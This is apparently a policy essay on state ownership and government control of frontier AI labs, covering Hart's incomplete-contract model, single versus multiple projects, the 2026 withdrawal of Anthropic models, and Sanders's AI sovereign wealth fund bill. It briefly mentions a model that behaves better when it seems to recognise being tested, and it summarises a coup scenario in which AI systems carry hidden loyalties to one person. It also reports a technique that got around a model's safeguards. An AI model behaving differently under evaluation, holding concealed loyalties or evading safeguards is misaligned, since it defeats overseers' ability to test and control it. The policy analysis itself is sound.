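Public operation is better when 3(1 − h)² is greater than 8(1 − h) − 4. Writing x for 1 − h, this becomes 3x² − 8x + 4 > 0, or (3x − 2)(x − 2) > 0. Since x is never more than 1, the second bracket is negative, so the first must be negative too. Public operation is therefore better when x is below 2/3, or equivalently when h is above 1/3.

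| Harm as a share of savings | Value to society, private owner | Value to society, public manager | Best possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −2.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The private owner makes a profit of 4 in every row, including the last, where society would be better off if the owner had made no effort. The public manager never does serious damage but always makes too little effort, because half the reward goes to the government.

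The threshold for h rises if the government can replace the manager. Hart and colleagues assume that a replaceable manager gets a smaller share, since the government can keep the idea and hire someone else to carry it out. If the manager's share falls from a half to a quarter, public operation is better only when h exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. As the share falls towards zero, the threshold approaches 1/2.

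This poses a difficulty for the Schneier and Sanders plan. The best AI researchers are very hard to replace, which in the model should help them bargain for a good share of what their ideas are worth. A civil-service pay scale would stop the government from paying them that share.

The manager's share matters even more when the manager can also improve quality. Suppose effort i on improvements is worth 4√i, the same as effort on savings. A private owner has to sell each improvement to the government and gets half its value. An irreplaceable public manager also gets half, so the threshold stays at 1/3. But if the public manager gets only a quarter of the value of savings and improvements, the threshold rises to about 0.63. AI models have improved a great deal in a few years, and a public operator that was bad at improving them would have to prevent a lot of harm to make up for it.

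### What counts as harm in AI

AI companies are often tempted to save time. Suppose a tester notices that a new model behaves better when it appears to recognise that it is being tested. Finding out why might delay the release by a month. A contract can require the test, but the people writing it can't specify in advance how long the company should spend investigating each strange result.

A private company has reason to prevent the harms its customers notice. A law firm, for example, will change suppliers if its model invents court cases. Hart and colleagues point out that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives when competition is perfect and customers can judge quality. In ordinary uses of AI, such as checking accounts or writing code, companies probably ignore little harm, and private operation does well.

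Safety is different because much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss. Suppose that skipping some checks saves $8 million and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million, so h, the harm per dollar saved, is 1.25. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm never exceeds the saving, though they say the opposite case is easy to analyse. Here, the private owner would still skip the checks, at a net cost to society of $6 million, and a public manager would not propose skipping them.

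The example suggests that h varies a great deal within a single company, so a state could run the tests for dangerous abilities, or the riskiest training runs, and leave the accounting software to private firms. The example cannot show that h is above 1/3 for AI as a whole, because nobody knows the real chance of the accident it describes.

Regulation further weakens the case for state operation. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract. Once a regulator can require a particular test and check that the company did it properly, the company can no longer legally save money by skipping it. The case for state operation then rests on the harm that regulators cannot specify or detect.

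Another assumption in the model is that the government takes all harm into account. A government racing China to build the most powerful AI might not, and it could pay its managers bonuses for speed. It would then cut the same corners as a private owner. Politicians may also have their own motives. According to Hart and colleagues, a politician who takes bribes will tend to privatise too much, because a private contract is worth more to whoever pays the bribe. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will privatise too little.

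A bigger difference between prisons and AI is that running the only frontier AI project might make someone more powerful than the rest of the state, which running a prison does not do.

### One project or several

Much of the debate about state operation is about whether there should be only one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single project with several on racing, security and power. It finds that a single project's effects on racing and security are much less clear than supporters tend to assume.

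Competition to release the best model gives companies a reason to neglect safety, and merging them into a single project would remove that reason. But Forethought notes that teams within a single project could still race one another, and that regulation could slow down several separate projects. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research.

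The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause for safety work at the crucial moment. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause while ahead.

Security looks like the best argument for state operation. A single project has fewer systems to protect, and a government can bring in its intelligence agencies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or its own disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. But a single project holding the best model would also be the most attractive target for attackers. Military secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the Manhattan Project, from passing its research to the Soviet Union.

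Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice that something was wrong, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. Its paper presents an argument rather than measurements, but the state of the industry in late 2026 supports one part of it. Several companies have models of similar ability, so there are outside experts whom a merger could absorb.

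*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone might use a state-run frontier AI project to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that could do those jobs might be loyal to one person, perhaps secretly.

In one fictional scenario, the head of a US government project gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into each new generation, including the systems the military buys. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the project's head sends the army's robots to surround the White House.

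The scenario requires AI well beyond today's, and Davidson and colleagues stress that a company's chief executive could attempt the same thing. A single project makes it easier because nobody outside it would know enough to find the hidden loyalty, and no competitor's systems would be monitoring the compromised ones. Every part of the government would also depend on the same supplier, so one successful deception would reach all of them.

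This argues against a single project, and only partly against public ownership. Hart and colleagues point out that state-owned firms can compete with one another. In 1952 the US government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. A government could do the same with two or three AI laboratories that check each other's models. The laboratories would still answer to one president, though, and the security and computing gains from merging would be smaller.

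### Safeguards and partnerships

If a government does create a single project, Davidson and colleagues want the legislature, the courts and, if possible, allied governments to oversee it. The legislature might have to approve senior appointments, and several people would have to agree to especially important decisions. Formal rules would forbid using the AI for the political gain of a person or party. Private companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them, so that the public would not depend on one office.

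These rules would probably help at the start, when the project still needed Congress for money and staff. Forethought asks what would make the project keep following them once it had enormous power. A company that stopped selling good models would lose customers to a competitor, but a state project that stopped sharing its models would only be breaking a policy, which the politicians in charge could change.

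Davidson and colleagues prefer partnerships between governments and companies to nationalisation. Belfield sets out the most detailed version, a project led by the United States with democratic allies and private companies. It most closely resembles the shared F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds fighters for the United States and several allies. The partners would start with a pilot, build larger computing clusters if the pilot worked, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Companies would make a profit, which Belfield thinks is the most likely way to get their willing help.

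Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements. Private projects come last on legitimacy, security and safety. A national project comes first on security but last on avoiding hostility, conflict and misuse. The allied project comes first on everything except security, where it is second, and feasibility, where it is last. Its low feasibility is a serious problem because it would need many governments and companies to agree.

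Allies would provide an outside check that Congress cannot. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips, so either could slow the project by withdrawing. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions. If the partnership absorbed every other project, it would become the single project that Forethought warns about, even with several countries involved.

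*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the risks of a US national project with those of a lightly regulated private industry. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI. They think a national project would greatly reduce misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, because fewer people could steal or download the models. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and the risk of war or lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the national project.

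### Speed and talent

The most common objection is that governments are slow. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), by an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, recalls the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. It predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished" and that legislators would fight over which district got the data centres.

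Healthcare.gov is a reason to doubt that a government could build frontier AI from nothing, but a weaker reason to oppose taking over a company that already has a working model, or hiring a contractor. The harder problem is keeping a company working after a takeover. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard, argues that AI labs have no reliable method to hand over, and that their success depends on luck, quick decisions and the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers. Many of these researchers are already rich, and California law lets them leave for a competitor.

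jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic, step by step, to build models that its staff object to. People stop working late. Three or four important researchers leave, and reorganising their teams slows everyone else down. Investors take fright, the company can no longer pay for its computing, and the government has to bail it out. Classified work and new reporting rules then slow it further. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

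The story is invented, but Meta's experience makes part of it believable. Meta offered top researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still had not caught up. If Meta could not build a leading team with money and chips, a government could not count on getting one by buying a data center.

Meta's trouble also offers some hope for a public laboratory, because it suggests that the best researchers want more than money. OpenAI attracted them when it was a non-profit, and Schneier and Sanders expect some staff of both companies to welcome a return to their original mission. If the government took over after a collapse, staff would also have fewer well-paid alternatives. But they would need to believe in what the government was doing with their work, and the researchers in jhallard's account leave because they don't.

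Whether losing the lead matters depends on the purpose. A public laboratory that was six months behind could still serve teachers and tax offices well, but it would be much less useful for defending computer networks against someone with a newer model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that nationalisation would also weaken the country as a whole, because the United States got ahead in technology by letting new firms try things without asking officials first. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and a state monopoly would shut out new entrants.

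### Who decides what the AI says

Under state operation, a government employee would decide which sources an AI model trusts when people ask it about vaccines, history or whom to vote for. The Washington Examiner article imagines one administration giving more weight to the Wall Street Journal and the next preferring the New York Times. The Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want Donald Trump in charge of the AI industry, and advises them not to create powers they wouldn't give their opponents.

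Private owners, whom voters cannot remove, make these choices too. Schneier and Sanders argue that a public model could be open about how it worked and would have no advertisers to please. That is an advantage over a company such as Meta, where one person controls the shareholder votes. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a government could publish instructions to the model that still favoured the government.

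Several models would protect people better than a single model, even an honest one. If private companies could adapt the state's model, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, users who distrusted the official version could choose another. But all the versions would share any slant left by the original training, so independent models would still be worth keeping.

Private ownership does not keep the government out of these decisions either. R Street gives the example of Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war and a comedian's jokes about the president, even though the government owned no shares in those broadcasters.

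## Government control without ownership

A government can control what an AI company does without owning any of it. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide and OpenAI to hold back a third, without holding shares in either company.

### How the government withdrew two models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers:

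1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence. But another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt forced to seek permission could not sue on the basis of the first clause.

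Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's newest models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.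 According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only minor, known faults that other companies' models could also find.

On June 26, Commerce let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable was available worldwide the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos returned more slowly because Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of partners. In return for the lifting of controls, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments or if circumstances change.

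The withdrawal's effect on safety is unclear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, the government had a weak case for taking the model away from everyone while Anthropic improved it.

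### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the norm.

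The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI had waited for clearance although no law required it to, and it released the model broadly the next day.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce controlled Anthropic's models with an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally required for a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but that applying one to every foreign national in the world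 was unprecedented.

Export controls are legally difficult to apply to Fable because its users never receive a copy of it. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already covered it. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its letter applied equally to Canadians.

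Commerce might reply that access lets foreigners extract the technology through distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that a particular answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

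The courts never settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once the models were back. Export decisions are unusually hard to challenge because the U.S. Code exempts them from the law people normally use to contest federal agencies' decisions. A challenger could still argue, as Legion did, that Commerce exceeded its powers. But a company that loses money every day its product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

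### De facto licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now controls what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two products, so it complied when the administration asked. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the voluntary programme was really a compulsory approval system.

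"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is less clear how well it describes later releases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all brought out new leading models in the autumn, so the system did not obviously slow them down. The rules are secret, though, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies had to agree to.

Officials finished the framework around the end of July and did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). One of the records is the seven-page framework itself. Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops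 companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these are the big companies, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A start-up would struggle to prepare for a review whose criteria it had never read. However, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework does not cover open models. Their developers therefore do not face the review, but the exemption leaves a large gap in the government's control.

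The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. A president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democrats, or delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but there might be none even if it had, because the rules and the list of partners are both secret.

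### Other ways to direct a company

The US government can use at least six policy tools, including export controls and pre-release testing, without running an AI company or buying a claim to its profits.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it can compel | Who can contest it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Commerce identifies a national security risk | A licence before foreigners receive the technology | The company or its customers, with limited access to the courts |
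| Pre-release testing | A model does well on a classified hacking test | Officially nothing | A developer can decline to take part, at its own risk |
| Procurement terms | An agency buys AI, or bans a supplier | Conditions on the product and its use | The company, in court |
| Emergency production powers | The president decides that national defence requires them | Priority for government orders | The company, in court |
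| Security rules | A company does classified work or tries to patent a sensitive invention | Secrecy and limits on who may do the work | The company, mainly through administrative appeals |
| Golden share | The company plans something on an agreed list | Abandoning the plan | The company, if the plan falls outside the list |

Procurement has already led to a serious dispute. In February 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because, according to the digital rights group EFF, the company had resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. A government is entitled to choose its own suppliers, but the label went well beyond that, because it would effectively have stopped government contractors, as well as agencies, from doing business with Anthropic. EFF estimates that it would have cost the company hundreds of millions of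 dollars if a court had not suspended it.

Most of these instruments let the government block something. The Defense Production Act is an exception because it can require companies to fill government orders first. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act more modestly, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. It is unclear whether a court would let a president use the act to demand a new kind of model, such as one without the usual safeguards.

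Security rules are easier to avoid. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret if publishing it would endanger national security, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. An AI company can avoid this by keeping its method secret instead of applying for a patent. But if it wants classified contracts, the staff who work on them need security clearances.

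### The golden share in U.S. Steel

With a golden share, the government's powers are part of the company's own charter. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the Trump administration could have blocked the deal on national security grounds. It agreed to the purchase in exchange for one special share which, unlike the government's shareholding in Intel, has no claim on profits. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel cannot:

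- change its name or move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- reduce the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028
- close or idle its American plants before agreed dates, apart from temporary stoppages

While Trump is president, he or someone he names decides whether to consent. The power then passes to government departments.

In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but to keep paying the roughly 800 workers so it could argue that it was not closing the plant. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the chief executive and said that the government would use its veto. U.S. Steel dropped the plan after the call, so the company's owner had to pay for work that its managers had wanted to end.

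A golden share in an AI company could carry vetoes over selling the company to foreigners, moving its weights abroad or releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities. If the list of vetoes were public, investors and competitors would at least know what the government could block, which they did not know about Anthropic before June 12. But the government got its share in U.S. Steel because Nippon needed its approval. An American AI company that raises money on the stock market does not need such approval, so the government would have to buy the share, pass a law or threaten the company with something else. The company would also keep residual control over everything not on the list.

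### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted something like this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They thought a full government takeover of AI development was legally, politically and practically unlikely. They expected the United States to use one policy lever after another as its security worries grew, with ownership as a last resort, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalisation.

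This forecast was broadly right. A security scare prompted the June interventions, and the government used powers it already had instead of buying anything. But Commerce went straight to an extreme measure and lifted it within three weeks, rather than tightening control steadily.

Commerce also applied pressure unevenly, singling out Anthropic while the company was fighting the Defense Department in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the decision. Officials did have a report of a weakness in Fable, so this doesn't prove that the government was retaliating. But a forecast based only on national security would have missed how much a company's relations with the administration might matter.

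### Cheap control and its costs

Control without ownership costs a government very little. The June letter took effect within hours, and Anthropic's investors remained responsible for its engineers, leases and losses. The government could also reverse its decision easily, whereas a takeover would have been hard to reverse.

Government control without ownership gives the public no share of the profits, only the usual taxes. It may not provide much safety either if the government controls only releases. The Commerce letter left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models inside the company. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI worry most about the companies' unreleased models.

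Citizens also have few ways to judge whether the government uses its power well. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that, days after the June order, officials told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Without these evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether a model was dangerous enough to withdraw or safe enough to release.

Congress could fix part of this by writing the power into law. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency that would have to prove its case. An independent expert would validate each finding, courts could review the result, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Such an agency would probably have needed more than a verbal description of the problem to take Fable offline. It might also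 act too slowly against a model that really was helping people break into hospitals, so it would need a short emergency power with a fixed end date.

### Private overseers with state approval

Some scholars would leave most of the checking to state-approved private bodies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make the arrangement voluntary and protect developers that meet an approved body's standards from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

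Under either plan, the report about Fable could have gone first to specialists with published standards and no dispute with Anthropic. They might have ordered a better filter without taking the model offline. Private bodies could also pay more than the civil service and change their tests as quickly as the models change. But a president could still send a letter like the one in June unless Congress limited that power.

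The main danger is that private overseers would go easy on the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage investments whose issuers were paying their fees, and many of those investments collapsed. The temptation could be worse in frontier AI, which has so few companies that losing one customer might ruin an overseer. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless overseer's licence. To do that, the government would need its own experts to recognise a bad safety test.

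## A half share for the public with voting rights

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the US government half the shares in every large AI company, with voting rights, at no charge. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists no action after the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee that day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But it is a complete bill, so it shows in detail how a large public stake could work.

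### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. OpenAI takes in that much in about a day and a half. The U.S. Senate text of the bill counts four kinds of business:

- AI data centres
- chips, networking equipment and other hardware for AI
- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations
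- advanced robotics

Besides the companies that build chatbots, these definitions cover chip makers such as NVIDIA and large liquid-cooled data centres, even those used only to stream films.

A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would then fall only on the AI company. Google, for example, would have to spin off Gemini. Large corporate splits usually take much longer than 90 days, and Google's AI is hard to separate from its other businesses because the company also uses Gemini to answer searches. The bill also bars firms with non-AI businesses from holding AI companies. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to give up their Anthropic shares.

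The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, unless the company had substantial business in its new home country.

### Paying a tax in new shares

To give the Treasury half, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. The bill overrides any limit in a company's charter on issuing shares. The new shares have to match the old ones class by class, so the government would get half the votes even where some shares carry more votes than others. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%. Anthropic would have to issue a second copy of the single share that lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors. The government and the trust would then hold one each, and might deadlock over every director the trust now chooses alone.

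The idea of collecting this tax in shares comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they point out that copying each company's existing share classes would give the public more power in some companies than in others. They also considered a special share with the same votes and board seats in every company. They did not envisage a controlling stake.

The bill also taxes later share issues, including shares that companies give to their staff, although Sanders calls this a "one-time" tax. A company that sold 20 new shares to investors would have to give the government another 20, so the public stake would stay at half however often the company raised money.

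The bill sets a $1 million penalty for failing to file a tax return. A company that hands over too few shares faces a much larger penalty, calculated from a government stake of 60%. Leddy's news article *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* understates this second penalty, reporting that companies that fail to hand over the shares face the $1 million penalty.

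### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve for five years, own no AI shares, and stay out of the industry for five years afterwards.

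Sanders's office describes these lists as "bipartisan", but the leaders of the majority in each chamber would write all of them. They would have to consult the other party's senior committee members on five of the seven seats, but could ignore their advice. A party that held both chambers and the White House could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with friendly independents.

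Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the AI commission on the grounds that it is modelled on the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept a narrow protection from removal in a companion case. But the court based that exception on the long history of independent monetary policy, and an AI commission has no such history.

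The commission's best hope may be a line in the main ruling. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as acknowledging that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". The commission could argue that it has no executive power because private investors also vote shares. A court would probably be sceptical, because the commission would be using federal property to carry out public policy.

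The commission would also elect directors to each company's board. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" there. The bill goes further and requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. In most US companies the candidates with the most votes win, and some private shareholders never vote, so a commission with half of all possible votes could often elect the whole board.

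These directors would have five goals, none of them profit: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Suppose they delayed a model for six months over a safety worry and the company lost $2 billion. Shareholders can normally sue directors who disregard the company's interests, but the bill would give these directors immunity for this decision. The American Action Forum notes that the immunity would also cover other directors who voted the same way. Directors could hardly put safety first without some such protection, but it would also protect careless directors, because almost any bad decision can be presented as good for workers or the public.

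### The yearly payment

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the fund would be worth about $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Five per cent of that a year is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

For the fund to reach $7 trillion, the taxed companies would have to be worth $14 trillion, so the tax would have to cover much of the technology industry. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, estimated in June that the fund would get a little over $1 trillion from Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini, if Gemini were a separate company. At 5% a year, that would pay each American about $150 annually.

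Congress would also have to vote for the payment, which Sanders's office calls an "annual dividend". The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, and Congress could spend all of that money on hospitals instead of cheques.

The source of the cash is also unclear. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a quarter. If the companies paid dividends of 1% of their combined value, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 per American.

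The fund could sell shares to make up the difference. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it could do this regularly without diluting its influence. That seems wrong, because the bill tops up the fund when a company issues shares but not when the fund sells them. A fund that sold 5% of its holding every year would go from owning half of each company to about 30% in ten years. In an earlier article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed borrowing against the shares instead, which would let the fund keep its votes but leave it in debt if prices fell.

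### Who loses if share prices fall

The tax itself would lower share prices in two ways. Dilution would halve the price of each share, to $41.50 in Anthropic's case, but the $7 trillion estimate already allows for this. Investors might also value the whole company less because its new directors cared less about profit. If that halved Anthropic's value, each share would fall again, to $20.75.

Only this further fall would shrink the fund:

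| Fall in the companies' total value | Value of the fund | 5% payment | Per American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 20% | $5.6 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| 80% | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $210 |

Sanders has since proposed a bill that could cause such a fall. The bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until new safety rules were in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A pause might well be worth the money, but families who had come to rely on the payments would have a reason to oppose it.

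If AI companies lost value, the fund would bear half the loss, because it would own half the shares. If the companies' value fell from $14 trillion to $7 trillion, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and Congress would have to cut any health or housing programme that relied on the fund, or pay for it some other way. Sanders's office says that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares and would not owe the companies' debts.

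Many of the private shareholders are ordinary savers. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the index has over $20,000 in those eight companies. The tax would take half of whatever part of that $20,000 was in AI, and the saver would get back perhaps $1,000 a year.

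A fund invested in a single industry has no other investments to offset its losses if that industry crashes. Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a precedent, but Bruenig points out that Norway keeps that diversified fund separate from its large stakes in particular companies, such as its 67% of the energy company Equinor. The Sanders plan looks more like the Equinor stake. The bill does forbid the fund from bailing out failing AI companies, although Congress could still rescue them with other money.

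### Whether shared knowledge creates a debt

Sanders's case for taking the shares without payment rests on where AI came from:

1. Companies built their AI models from humanity's shared knowledge.
2. People who supply a resource deserve a share of the wealth it produces.
3. The public therefore deserves a share of the wealth from AI.
4. It should get that share by owning half of the companies.

The first step is mostly true. Companies train models on huge quantities of books, journalism, code and conversation, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the models would be worthless without this data. But being essential does not determine how much an input's suppliers should get. The models would also be worthless without chips, and nobody concludes from this that NVIDIA deserves half of OpenAI.

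The second step is more controversial. The Volokh Conspiracy objects that houses, phones and refrigerators all depend on knowledge that other people built up, so the same reasoning could justify confiscating almost anything. Knowledge also differs from oil, to which Sanders compares it, because use does not deplete it. And Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in Leddy's article that Norway and Alaska built their oil funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

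A defender of the bill could answer that people can lose out even when they keep their knowledge. A model trained on an illustrator's pictures can take the illustrator's customers, whereas a refrigerator does not compete with the physicists whose work made it possible. But this gives the illustrator a much stronger claim than the general public has. The Volokh Conspiracy says that people whose work was copied illegally should sue, and that giving shares to the government would do nothing for them.

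Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that lawsuits depend on the details of each case and would leave most creators with nothing. The companies also used people's conversations, faces and voices, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think everyone has an equal claim to these. They cite a 2025 settlement in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI gave the people it had harmed a 23% stake. The settlement shows that shares can work as compensation, but these shares went to the victims rather than the government.

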